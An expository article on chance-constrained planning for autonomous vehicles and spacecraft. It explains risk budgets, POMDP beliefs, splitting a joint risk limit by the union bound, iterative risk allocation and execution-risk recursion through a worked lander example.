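# Dividing a Fixed Risk Limit Among Contingencies an Agent Cannot Yet Tell Apart

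## One risk limit and several possible worlds

Chance-constrained planning is the study of how to act well while keeping a plan's total probability of failure at or below a preset limit. This limit is called the risk budget, written Δ. A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of some bad event stay at or below a stated number. The term "chance-constrained" comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, treated planning over time under uncertainty as a search for good decision rules.

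*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a passenger in a small automated aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The aircraft must avoid a no-fly zone and a storm whose future position is uncertain. The passenger accepts a 1% chance that the itinerary fails but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. Asking for zero risk would usually be pointless, because a large enough gust can push any aircraft off its path.

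A risk limit is useful because the plan with the best average result can still fail almost every time. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, compare a plan that has a 1% chance of paying 10,000 and otherwise pays nothing with a plan that has a 99% chance of paying 100. The averages are 100 and 99, so maximizing the average alone means choosing the first plan, even though it pays nothing 99% of the time.

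The risk limit is harder to use well when the agent does not know what situation it is in. A hidden case is a situation the agent may be in but cannot yet tell apart from other possible ones. The same action may be safe in one hidden case and dangerous in another, and the single limit has to cover both.

### A lander that cannot see the ground

A spacecraft is about to land on ground that is firm with probability 0.8 and soft with probability 0.2. It can descend in two ways.

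| Descent | Value | Crash probability, firm ground | Crash probability, soft ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1% | 20% |
| Slow | 6 | 1% | 1% |

The risk budget is 3%. The value depends only on the descent chosen, and crashes count only against the budget. This is artificial, since a crashed lander does no science, but it keeps value and risk separate in the arithmetic. The lander may carry a radar that reads "firm" or "soft" and is right 90% of the time on either kind of ground.

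The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden cases, given what it has observed. Before any reading the belief is 0.8 firm and 0.2 soft. Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ after an observation $o$:

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\, b(s')}$$

The radar reads "firm" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After that reading, the probability of firm ground is 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%. The radar reads "soft" with probability 0.26, and the probability of soft ground is then 0.18/0.26, or 69.2%. Almost a third of the "soft" readings are false alarms because soft ground is rare.

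The general model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts in steps and sees the state only through imperfect observations. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, the rewards, and the probability of each observation in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot always tell a corridor from a corner. When the state can change, updating the belief takes an extra step. The agent must work out where its action may have taken it before it applies Bayes' rule to what it observed. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third is a goal it can recognize, and the other three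 look identical. The robot is equally likely to be in any of those three when it tries to move east. This works 90% of the time and otherwise moves it west, though a move off either end of the row leaves it in place. After the move, it does not see the goal. Its belief in squares one, two and four shifts from a third each to 10%, 45% and 45%.

A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a tree, with an action at the root, one arc for each possible observation, and another action at the end of each arc. An observation branch is the part of a policy that applies after a particular sequence of observations. The lander with radar has two branches, so it has four policies that involve no randomness (direct or slow after "firm", combined with direct or slow after "soft"). Without radar, it has one branch and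 two such policies.

A lander without radar cannot follow the plan "descend directly on firm ground and slowly on soft ground," although it would be an excellent plan, worth 9.2 on average with a 1% chance of a crash. The lander has received the same signals whether the ground is firm or soft, so any rule it runs must produce the same descent, or the same odds of each descent, in both cases. In every POMDP, an action can depend on the hidden state only through observations that carry information about it. The agent can use its belief in place of the full history without losing anything because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief contains everything the past reveals about the present state.

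### The best plan without radar

One tempting shortcut is to plan for the most likely case. The ground is probably firm, a direct descent onto firm ground crashes 1% of the time, and 1% is inside the budget. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that the most probable state is not in general a sufficient basis for acting, and here it gives the wrong answer. Averaged over the belief, always descending directly crashes with probability

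0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%,

which breaks the limit. Always descending slowly crashes with probability 1%, which leaves two percentage points of the budget unused and yields a value of 6.

The lander can do better if it may choose at random. Suppose it descends directly with probability $p$. The risk is then $4.8\%\,p + 1\%\,(1-p)$, which reaches the 3% limit at $p = 2/3.8$, or 52.6%. The value at that probability is 6 + 4 × 0.526 = 8.1. No plan available to a lander without radar does better within the limit, since value and risk both rise linearly with $p$.

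Ono, El Chamie and colleagues prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) that a problem with K constraints never needs a mixture of more than K + 1 plans, so two plans suffice for a single risk limit. They also applied mixing to the choice of a landing site on Mars, using real terrain and a risk limit of 0.1%. The best mixture used a plan with a 0.016% probability of failure in 84.9% of cases and one with a 0.574% probability in the rest. The gain was tiny, because the expected driving distance after landing was 645.49 for the safer plan and 641.02 for the riskier one. Mixing also lowered the cost in only 37 of their 200 randomly generated obstacle courses. The gain depends heavily on the problem, though, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that policies without randomness can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it. The earlier lander example shows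 a fairly large gain, with 8.1 against 6.

It is less clear whether a coin flip is an acceptable way to meet a safety limit. With 1,000 landers, the mixture is easy to defend, because sending about 526 down directly and 474 slowly should cause about 30 crashes. With one lander, Ono and colleagues concede that the answer depends on the observer. For anyone who has seen the coin come up "direct", the descent has a 4.8% chance of a crash, which exceeds the limit. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, also avoid randomness for practical reasons. They restrict their planner to deterministic policies, partly because mission staff can more easily interpret and repeat them, and they cite earlier arguments that random policies are hard to execute reliably when several agents are involved. Under that restriction, a lander has to descend slowly every time.

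### What a budget can be divided among

Risk allocation means dividing the risk budget into parts. Writers use the phrase for at least three different divisions, and the arithmetic differs among them.

A plan can fail at several steps, or by breaking any of several requirements. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, plan the path of a car that must avoid every other vehicle at every time step. They give each pair of vehicle and time step an equal share of the limit. With two other vehicles, ten time steps and a 3% limit, each share is 0.15%. Keeping each risk within its share keeps the total within the limit, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If the lander first had to make an engine burn with a 1% chance of destroying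 it, a planner using this rule would leave 2% for the descent. The shares can also be unequal. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) sets one bound on the total collision probability over all steps, so that the planner can allow more risk at the steps where it improves the plan most.

Division among hidden cases works differently, and Ren and colleagues have this one as well. Another car may go straight or turn at an intersection, and their model gives each possibility its own probability $\pi_k$ and its own permitted risk $\epsilon_k$. The requirement is

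$$\sum_k \pi_k \epsilon_k = \epsilon,$$

a weighted average where the steps and vehicles had a sum. Equal treatment therefore means that each hidden case gets the whole limit, not a fraction of it. In the car example, each vehicle and time step would keep its 0.15% whether the other car turns or not. The lander's random mixture divides its budget very unequally: the crash probability is 1% if the ground is firm and 11% if it is soft, and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. A comfortable average can hide a bad case in this way. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) treats uncertainty about the current state as a source of risk in its own right on these grounds, since the expected cost of an action can be low even when a sizable part of the belief lies on costly states.

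The lander did not exactly choose those two figures. It has one dial, the probability of descending directly, and turning it moves the soft-ground risk while the firm-ground risk stays at 1%. Future observations are what give it more dials. With radar, it can pick one crash probability $r_F$ for the branch after "firm" and another, $r_S$, for the branch after "soft", subject to

$$0.74\, r_F + 0.26\, r_S \le 3\%.$$

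This is again a weighted average, but the weights are the probabilities of the readings, not of the ground types, and the lander will know its reading when it acts. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, built a planner for such problems. It searches through possible future beliefs and discards branches whose execution risk, the probability of failing from a given belief onward, is too high. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) contrasts this kind of search with methods that divide a budget among constraints and then solve an ordinary deterministic problem with tighter margins.

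### A limit is not a penalty

The older and simpler way to make a planner careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it fails. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a stated limit instead, because a target failure probability is easy for users to understand and industries such as aviation often write their requirements that way. The two approaches can produce different behavior, as the lander example shows.

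Suppose each crash subtracts M units of value. The direct descent is then worth 10 − 0.048M and the slow one 6 − 0.01M. If M is below about 105.3, the best plan is always to descend directly, at 4.8% risk. If M is above that threshold, the best plan is always to descend slowly, at 1% risk. At the threshold, the two descents and every mixture of them are tied, so no value of M makes the 52.6% mixture, which uses the full risk budget, the only best plan.

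Random choice does not cause the problem. Ayton and Williams give an example with three actions, in which the permitted failure probability is 0.004 times the expected reward. One action is too risky, one is very cautious, and the one in between is the best that the limit permits. The planner takes the risky action when the penalty is below 125 and the cautious one when it is above 125, and never takes the one in between.

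Under a penalty, unlike under a limit, the amount of risk allowed also depends on the stakes. At M = 120, the lander descends slowly. If the value of the direct descent rises from 10 to 12 and the penalty stays the same, the lander descends directly every time, at 4.8% risk, although nobody has decided to tolerate more crashes. Ono and colleagues note more generally that a large negative utility for failure cannot guarantee any bound on its probability.

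Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument for machine learning, where developers often add requirements to the training objective with fixed weights. In one experiment, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because raising a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. They grant that in convex problems (roughly, those where blending two permitted solutions gives a permitted solution at least as good as the blend of their results) the correct weight makes the best permitted solution an optimum of the penalized problem. There may be other optima, however, as in the lander example at 105.3. They also think penalties may be better when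 the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement.

A fixed limit does not penalize risk that stays below it. If the direct descent were worth 6.01 instead of 10, the best policy would still choose it 52.6% of the time, raising the crash probability from 1% to 3% for a gain of about 0.005. Ayton and Williams object to constant limits for this reason and let the permitted risk grow with the expected reward, which seems closer to how mission designers think. A chance constraint also treats all failures alike, however severe. Ren and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version based on conditional value at risk, an average over the worst outcomes, which limits the size of violations as well as their frequency.

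## Splitting a joint risk limit into separate limits

The term "risk allocation" comes from problems with no hidden cases, where a planner divides a risk limit among time steps and requirements, and the plan does not depend on anything learned later. The limit is a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that the plan breaks at least one of several requirements. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) introduces the idea with a racing car that must finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver varies the distance from the wall, cutting close at the corner, where a narrow margin saves time, and staying well clear on the straight, where it saves none.

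Computing the joint probability exactly requires integrating a distribution over every requirement and time step at once, and this integral generally has no closed form. Planners therefore replace the joint limit with separate limits that are easier to check.

### Why separate limits are enough

Let $A_i$ be the event that the plan breaks requirement $i$, for $N$ requirements. The planner chooses shares $\delta_i \ge 0$ that sum to at most Δ and keeps the probability of each $A_i$ at or below its share. Then

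$$P(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_N) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^N P(A_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^N \delta_i \;\le\; \Delta.$$

The first step is the union bound, by which the probability that a run fails is at most the sum of the probabilities of breaking each requirement. That sum equals the average number of requirements broken per run, which is at least the probability of failure because every failed run breaks at least one. The bound holds whether or not failures are independent, though correlation can make the sum overstate the risk.

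The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ten requirements that always fail together, each with probability 0.5%, have a joint risk of 0.5%, but their individual risks sum to 5%. Under a 1% limit, this method would reject a plan that is safe enough. The decomposition is older than its name, and Ono and colleagues, in their paper on the automated aircraft, credit it to András Prékopa, who worked on optimization under uncertainty.

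### From a share of risk to a safety margin

Under Gaussian noise, each separate limit turns into an ordinary constraint on the planned path. Suppose a requirement says that $h^\top x \le g$, where $x$ is the vehicle's actual state. The state varies around its planned value $\bar{x}$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so $h^\top x$ has standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}$. Then

$$P(h^\top x > g) \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h^\top \bar{x} \le g - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

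where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The planned path has to stay $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ inside the original boundary. For a single linear requirement this is exact, and all the conservatism comes from the union bound. If the system is linear and its disturbances have a known spread, the planner can compute $\sigma$ before it chooses a path. Once it has fixed the shares, no random quantities remain and a standard optimizer can do the rest.

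Suppose the lander must fly an approach before its descent, and the mission team sets aside 1 percentage point of the 3% budget for the approach. The approach has ten requirements, each a minimum clearance at one time step, and the position error has a standard deviation of 10 meters throughout. At one step the lander passes a ridge, and passing closer saves fuel. The other nine steps are over open ground with plenty of room.

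| Division of the 1% | Ridge: share | Ridge: margin | Other nine: share each | Other nine: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1% | 3.09 σ (30.9 m) | 0.1% | 3.09 σ (30.9 m) |
| Unequal | 0.91% | 2.36 σ (23.6 m) | 0.01% | 3.72 σ (37.2 m) |

Both rows add up to 1%. The unequal split lets the lander pass 7.3 meters closer to the ridge. The path doesn't have to change at the other steps if it already keeps at least 37.2 meters of clearance there.

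The returns from a larger share of the risk diminish quickly. An extra 0.01% of risk shrinks the margin by about 0.03 standard deviations when the share is near 0.1%, but by only about 0.004 when it is near 0.91%. If a second ridge mattered just as much as the first, the best plan would therefore give each of them 0.46%, for margins of 2.60 standard deviations.

In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a conference paper from later in 2008, Ono and Williams use this curvature to prove that finding the best split is a convex problem when the cost is convex, the system is linear and Gaussian, and Δ is at most 50%. In a convex problem, a split that no small change can improve is the best overall.

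### Finding the binding requirements

In the lander example it is obvious which requirement matters. In a problem with hundreds of requirements, the planner usually finds out only by solving it. Ono and Williams's algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, does this repeatedly:

1. Give every requirement the same share, Δ/N.
2. Find the best path that respects the resulting margins.
3. Find the slack requirements, meaning those whose margins the path does not touch. For each one, compute the actual probability $p_i$ that the path breaks it, which is below its share.
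4. Lower each slack share part of the way toward that probability, to $\alpha\delta_i + (1-\alpha)p_i$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the binding requirements, whose margins the path does touch. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and that the lander's path has a 0.001% chance of breaking each of the nine slack requirements, however close it flies to the ridge. The first round lowers their shares from 0.1% to 0.031% each. This frees 0.62% and raises the ridge's share to 0.72%, for a margin of 2.45 standard deviations. The second round lowers the slack shares to 0.01% each and raises the ridge's share to 0.91%, which is the unequal split in the table. Further rounds could cut the margin only to 2.33.

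No round can make the plan worse. Step 4 tightens only margins that the path was not touching, and it stops before they reach the path, so the old path stays permitted. Step 5 then loosens the margins that were constraining the path. However, the algorithm may stop too early. If all ten requirements are binding under the equal split, there is no slack to collect and the algorithm stops, even if moving risk from one binding requirement to another would improve the plan.

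Ono and Williams tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, using real depth data from Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible for 20 five-second steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it.

| Method | Failure probability | Average altitude | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
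| Particle Control | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481.2 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation is an older, very cautious method that spreads the risk evenly over the steps. Particle Control draws random samples of the disturbances and looks for a path on which few enough samples fail. It flew lowest but exceeded the risk limit. This is unsurprising with 20 samples, since one failed sample already amounts to 5%. Planning the dive also took almost five times as long as the dive itself would. The best permitted altitude should lie between 51.1 and 55.2 meters, so the new method came within about 8% of it.

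The missing guarantee does not seem to matter much in practice. Ono and Williams compared Iterative Risk Allocation with a slower method that provably converges to the best split if it runs long enough, using 237 random problems and again a 5% limit. The slower method's average cost was 0.098 after 300 iterations, which took 26 seconds. Iterative Risk Allocation reached 0.091 in a third of a second. It did worse than the better of two versions of the slower method on only a few problems, each time by less than 0.01.

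### Requirements joined by "or"

All of this assumes that the vehicle must satisfy every requirement. To avoid a rectangular building, however, an aircraft needs to satisfy only one of several, by being to the left of the building, to the right, in front, or behind. The permitted region has a hole in it, so the problem is no longer convex.

Ono and colleagues add a second rule for these cases, called risk selection. The probability that at least one of several alternatives holds is at least as high as the probability that any given one holds. The planner can therefore pick one side of the building and require the aircraft to be on that side with the full reliability needed. It does not have to divide the risk limit among the alternatives, because satisfying any one of them is enough. In a racing-car version of the example, the car may take either of two routes, each with margins that keep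 the crash risk at 0.1%. The planner chooses the route that scores better on its objective.

This rule is also conservative. A vehicle that passes a thin pole on the left half the time and on the right the other half may almost never hit it, but the rule rejects this plan because neither side has a 99% probability. Such plans are rare when the vehicle follows one nominal path with small errors around it.

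The harder part is the number of combinations. Four sides at each of ten time steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to pass a single building. The paper's algorithm searches them as a tree, adding one choice of side at a time. At each branch it first solves an easier, linear version of the problem, which gives a lower bound on the objective value of any complete plan in that branch. If this bound is higher than the objective value of the best complete plan found so far, the algorithm drops the branch. It solves the full problem, with the shares of risk free to vary, only at the ends of the surviving branches.

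The comparison between this planner and an equal split used 100 maps, each with one randomly placed obstacle, ten time steps and a 1% risk limit. The optimized plans failed 0.96% of the time on average, so the two approximations together wasted very little of the limit. Plans with an equal split failed 0.022% of the time, using about a fiftieth of the limit. Optimizing the split reduced the average cost from 0.726 to 0.666 and gave a lower cost on every map, but it took 55 seconds instead of 0.4.

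In those figures, optimizing the split lowered the cost by 8% but raised the failure probability about 44-fold. Both plans respect the limit, so an operator who is indifferent to risk below 1% should prefer the optimized one, but an operator who chose 1% as a round number might well prefer the equal split.

### What the union bound wastes

How much of the budget the union bound wastes depends on how much the failures overlap. Ono and colleagues work through three cases, which are easy to apply to ten requirements at 0.1% each:

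- If no two failures can happen in the same run, the true risk is exactly 1% and nothing is wasted.
- If the failures are independent, the true risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9955%. In general the waste is roughly Δ²/2, which is negligible for small limits.
- If all ten always fail together, the true risk is 0.1%, and nine tenths of the budget does nothing.

Splitting the limit does little harm in the lander example because the earlier engine burn carries only a 1% risk. The lander reaches the descent 99% of the time, so allowing the remaining 2% risk there brings the total to 2.98%, just under the 3% limit. Using the other 0.02 percentage points would raise the probability of a direct descent from 26.3% to 26.8% and the value from 7.05 to 7.07.

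Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case than the last, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually imply hitting one at another. With a 5% limit, independent failures would waste about 0.12 percentage points, but in their earlier results the underwater vehicle left 1.3 points unused and the 237 random problems left 1.2 on average. Some of that may come from shares that the algorithm had not finished moving, but overlap between neighboring steps is a likely cause, since a vehicle that has drifted too far at one moment has probably drifted too far at the next.

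Finer time steps make this much worse, but they are useful because a vehicle checked at only ten moments could clip the ridge between two of them. If the planner checks the lander's approach at 1,000 moments and still splits the 1% equally, each moment gets 0.001% and the margin grows from 30.9 to 42.6 meters, even though the physical risk of flying a given path has hardly changed. Optimizing the split helps less here, because many of the new moments are near the ridge and the limits at all of those moments bind.

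Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, found that the union bound on a fixed path's collision risk quickly rises to a useless 100% as the steps get finer. They tested tighter bounds, of which the best was Hunter's inequality. It subtracts some of the overlaps:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i P(A_i) \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\in\tau} P(A_i \cap A_j),$$

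where $\tau$ is a set of pairs that links all the events without forming a loop. A run that breaks $k$ requirements adds $k$ to the first sum. Without loops, at most $k-1$ pairs can link those $k$ events, so the run still counts at least once after the subtraction. A cheaper version links only consecutive time steps. If the lander's ten requirements each fail with probability 0.1%, and each neighboring pair fails together with probability 0.05%, the cheaper version gives 1% − 9 × 0.05% = 0.55% instead of 1%.

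Patil and Tanaka compared the bounds on 100 random paths for a ground robot, taking 100,000 simulated runs of each path as the truth:

| Estimate | Mean error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 40.6% | 0.01 s |
| Hunter, consecutive steps only | 10.3% | 0.18 s |
| Hunter, best set of pairs | 8.6% | 2.41 s |
| Simulation | taken as the truth | 46.8 s |

The 40.6% figure does not carry over directly to a planner with a 1% limit. These paths avoided obstacles only if the robot followed them perfectly, so many were very risky and overlaps were common. Under a 1% limit, the union bound can overstate an accepted plan's risk by at most one percentage point, so the relevant loss is the good plans it causes the planner to reject.

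The consecutive-steps version looks like the best compromise for planning, since it removes most of the error and is still a sum over time steps. But it is harder to build into an optimizer than the union bound, because the overlaps change with the path. Patil and Tanaka left that to future work. A follow-up, *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022), extends the idea to continuous time, where even the overlap between two neighboring segments is hard to compute exactly. It subtracts a deliberately low estimate of the overlap, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

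### What researchers are still working on

Equal splits are still common. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) includes a version that limits the chance that any of $n$ reservoirs gets too full or too empty, and divides that risk equally among the $2n$ reservoir bounds. A nearly full reservoir then has half of its share reserved for getting too empty. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses the equal split as a baseline and notes that the underlying bound ignores dependence between requirements.

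Several splits can be equally good, and if a controller that replans many times a second switches from one to another between updates, its controls may jump. *Convex Chance-Constrained Stochastic Control under Uncertain Specifications* (Kato, Shima and Kashima, 2026) adds a small penalty to the cost, proportional to the sum of $1/\delta_i$. Under mild conditions, this leaves only one best split, makes it change smoothly with the starting state, and ensures that the shares add up to the whole budget.

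The test used a simulated hybrid car whose future speed was uncertain, with a 1.2% risk limit. An equal split made the controller run the engine harder and keep more charge in the battery than it needed. The optimized split allocated more of the allowed risk to the battery requirement as the charge approached its lower limit, which let the car use the electric motor more. Although the controller allocated the full 1.2%, the measured violation rate stayed close to zero.

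The margin formula probably explains much of this. In the test, Kato and colleagues used only the mean and variance of the noise and did not assume it was Gaussian, so their margin, $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, has to be safe for every distribution with those two values. At a share of 0.1%, the margin is 31.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 under Gaussian noise. The lander would have to pass the ridge at 316 meters instead of 31. Under assumptions this weak, the waste from the union bound may be a minor concern.

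Another open problem is how to choose the shares and the vehicle's steering corrections together. A feedback law is a rule that corrects deviations from the planned path. A good one reduces the spread $\sigma$, so the same share of risk requires a smaller margin. If feedback cut the lander's position error from 10 to 8 meters, its margin at the ridge would fall from 23.6 to 18.9 meters. However, stronger corrections are more likely to require more thrust than the engines can produce, and Ono and colleagues give that event a share of the risk limit too.

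When the feedback law is also being chosen, as in covariance steering, a spacecraft planning method that also shapes the spread of possible states, each margin is a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. One common approach alternates between improving the shares and the feedback. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, point out that this may not converge even to a locally best answer. They compute a list of feedback laws in advance and have the optimizer choose one law and the shares together, using close approximations of the Gaussian margin that standard solvers can handle. The resulting plan can only be as good as the best law on the list allows.

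## Tracking risk across the observations an agent may receive

A lander with radar gets a reading before it descends, and its plan can depend on that reading. The planner therefore has to divide the risk budget among possible readings as well as among steps. Dividing it among readings wastes none of it, because each run produces exactly one reading. A crash after "firm" and a crash after "soft" are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add exactly and the planner does not need the union bound.

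After a "firm" reading, there is still a 2.7% chance that the ground is soft, so a direct descent crashes with probability 0.973 × 1% + 0.027 × 20% = 1.51%. After a "soft" reading, the same descent crashes with probability 0.308 × 1% + 0.692 × 20% = 14.2%. Multiplying each result by the probability of its reading, 0.74 for "firm" and 0.26 for "soft", gives the risk that choosing a direct descent after that reading adds to the whole plan.

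| Choice | Crash probability in the branch | Added to total risk | Added to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct after "firm" | 1.51% | 1.12% | 7.40 |
| Slow after "firm" | 1% | 0.74% | 4.44 |
| Direct after "soft" | 14.2% | 3.68% | 2.60 |
| Slow after "soft" | 1% | 0.26% | 1.56 |

A deterministic policy uses one row for each reading, and its total risk and value are the sums of those rows. "Direct only after firm" has a total risk of 1.38% and a value of 8.96. Descending directly after either reading has a risk of 4.8%, the same as without radar, because that policy ignores the reading. Under the 3% budget, "direct only after firm" is the best deterministic policy. The best one without radar had a value of 6.

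### Risk now and risk later

A longer plan can fail at several moments, so the planner has to combine the risks of failure at each one. Santana and colleagues derived the execution risk of a POMDP policy to do this. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) restate the derivation in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* and extend it to continuous states and observations.

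Let $r(b)$ be the probability, under belief $b$, that the agent is in a failed state right now, and let $\mathrm{er}(b)$ be the execution risk from $b$ onward. The plan succeeds if the agent is safe now and stays safe afterward:

$$1 - \mathrm{er}(b) = (1 - r(b)) \cdot P(\text{safe later} \mid \text{safe now}).$$

After its next action the agent will receive one observation $o$, which leads to a new belief $b_o$. Let $q_o$ be the probability of that observation, given that the agent is safe now. The probability of staying safe is an average over the branches:

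$$P(\text{safe later} \mid \text{safe now}) = \sum_o q_o\,(1 - \mathrm{er}(b_o)) = 1 - \sum_o q_o\, \mathrm{er}(b_o).$$

Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging gives the recursion:

$$\mathrm{er}(b) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_o q_o\, \mathrm{er}(b_o).$$

The execution risk is the risk now, plus the probability of being safe now times the expected later risk. At the last step there is no later risk, so $\mathrm{er}(b) = r(b)$. The planner computes execution risk from the last step back to the root of the policy tree.

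The recursion is exact across time steps too, because it counts each failed run once, at its first failure. In the earlier example of ten requirements that always fail together, it gives the true risk of 0.1% instead of the union bound's 1%, because a run that survives the first step cannot fail at the others. But the planner must compute a separate belief for every history of actions and observations.

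### What survival reveals

Both $q_o$ and $b_o$ assume that the agent has been safe so far. To build this in, the planner removes the failed states from the belief and rescales the rest:

$$b_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{b(s)}{1 - r(b)} \quad \text{for every safe state } s.$$

It then updates this belief in the usual way. If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, then

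$$q_o = \sum_{s'} P(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{\text{safe}}(s), \qquad b_o(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{\text{safe}}(s)}{q_o}.$$

The new belief may include failed states again, because the action may have caused a failure. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019) explain in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* that the conditioning is necessary because, in their model, an agent that reaches a failed state can take no further action. An agent that is still acting therefore cannot have failed earlier.

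Suppose the lander briefly touches the ground with one leg before it uses its radar. This is harmless on firm ground but wrecks the lander 5% of the time on soft ground, so the touch carries a 1% risk. Survival is slight evidence that the ground is firm, so the probability that it is soft falls from 20% to 0.19/0.99, or 19.2%. The probability of a "soft" reading falls from 26% to 25.4%, and the risk of a direct descent after that reading falls from 14.2% to 13.9%. For a lander that survives the touch, "Direct only after firm" now carries a risk of 1.36%, so the total risk is 1% + 0.99 × 1.36% = 2.35%.

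The change in belief makes little difference to the total risk here. If the 1% risk came from the engine burn instead, the agent would learn nothing about the ground by surviving it, and the total would be 2.37%. Under a small risk budget, the agent nearly always survives, so it can never learn much from surviving.

Counting the same failure twice is a more serious mistake. A lander wrecked by the touch is still wrecked after the descent, so the probability of being wrecked after the descent (2.35%) already includes the probability of being wrecked after the touch (1%). A planner that added the two would get 3.35% and reject a plan that is well within the limit.

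The conditioning also complicates the computation, because the expected reward uses the ordinary observation probabilities and the risk uses those conditional on safety. A planner can attach both probabilities to each observation when there are only a few possible ones, but with a continuous sensor it has to sample. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that sampling separately for reward and risk would produce two trees, with no obvious way to apply one policy to both. They instead sample once, from the ordinary distribution, and compute the risk by reweighting each observation by how much more or less likely it is when the agent is safe. They also propose a faster approximation that uses the safe distribution for the rewards as well.

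### The allowance left for one branch

The recursion also gives the largest risk that one branch may take once the risks of the others are known. Setting $\mathrm{er}(b) \le \Delta$ and solving for branch $i$ gives

$$\mathrm{er}(b_i) \le \frac{1}{q_i}\left(\frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{j \ne i} q_j\, \mathrm{er}(b_j)\right).$$

The fraction inside the parentheses is the risk budget that remains after the current risk. The planner divides by $1 - r(b)$ because the agent can take later risks only if it survives the current one. After an engine burn with a 1% risk, the lander has 2%/0.99 = 2.02% left, whereas the union bound gives it only 2%.

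In the original example there is no earlier risk. If the lander descends directly after "firm", at 1.51%, the branch after "soft" may use up to

(3% − 0.74 × 1.51%) / 0.26 = 7.2%.

A direct descent carries a 14.2% risk, which exceeds this allowance, so a deterministic lander descends slowly and leaves most of the allowance unused. A lander that randomizes can descend directly in 47% of the "soft" cases, which uses the full budget and raises the value from 8.96 to 9.45. If the lander had first tested the ground with its leg, the allowance after "soft" would be only 3.6%.

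An allowance of 7.2% is more than twice the budget for the whole mission. Whether it is acceptable after the lander has read "soft" depends on when the limit applies. Because the formula divides by $q_i$, unlikely observations can receive much larger allowances, and a branch with a probability below 3% could fail every time if the other branches carried no risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example with three equally likely observations, after which the agent is safe with probability 10%, 100% and 100%. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a 30% limit on failure even though the first branch fails 90% of the time.

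They also object that a fixed limit becomes harder to meet as the plan gets longer. At a risk of 0.1% per step, a plan reaches a 3% limit after 30 steps. They propose rescaling the limit when the horizon grows. For a lander with one mission, this would defeat the purpose of the limit, since a longer mission offers more chances to crash. Rescaling makes more sense for a robot that replans indefinitely, where the planning horizon is a computational choice.

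### Why the best division is hard to find

The formula for a branch's allowance takes the other branches' risks as fixed. But each branch's risk depends on what the agent does there, which depends on that branch's allowance, so the planner has to choose all the allowances together.

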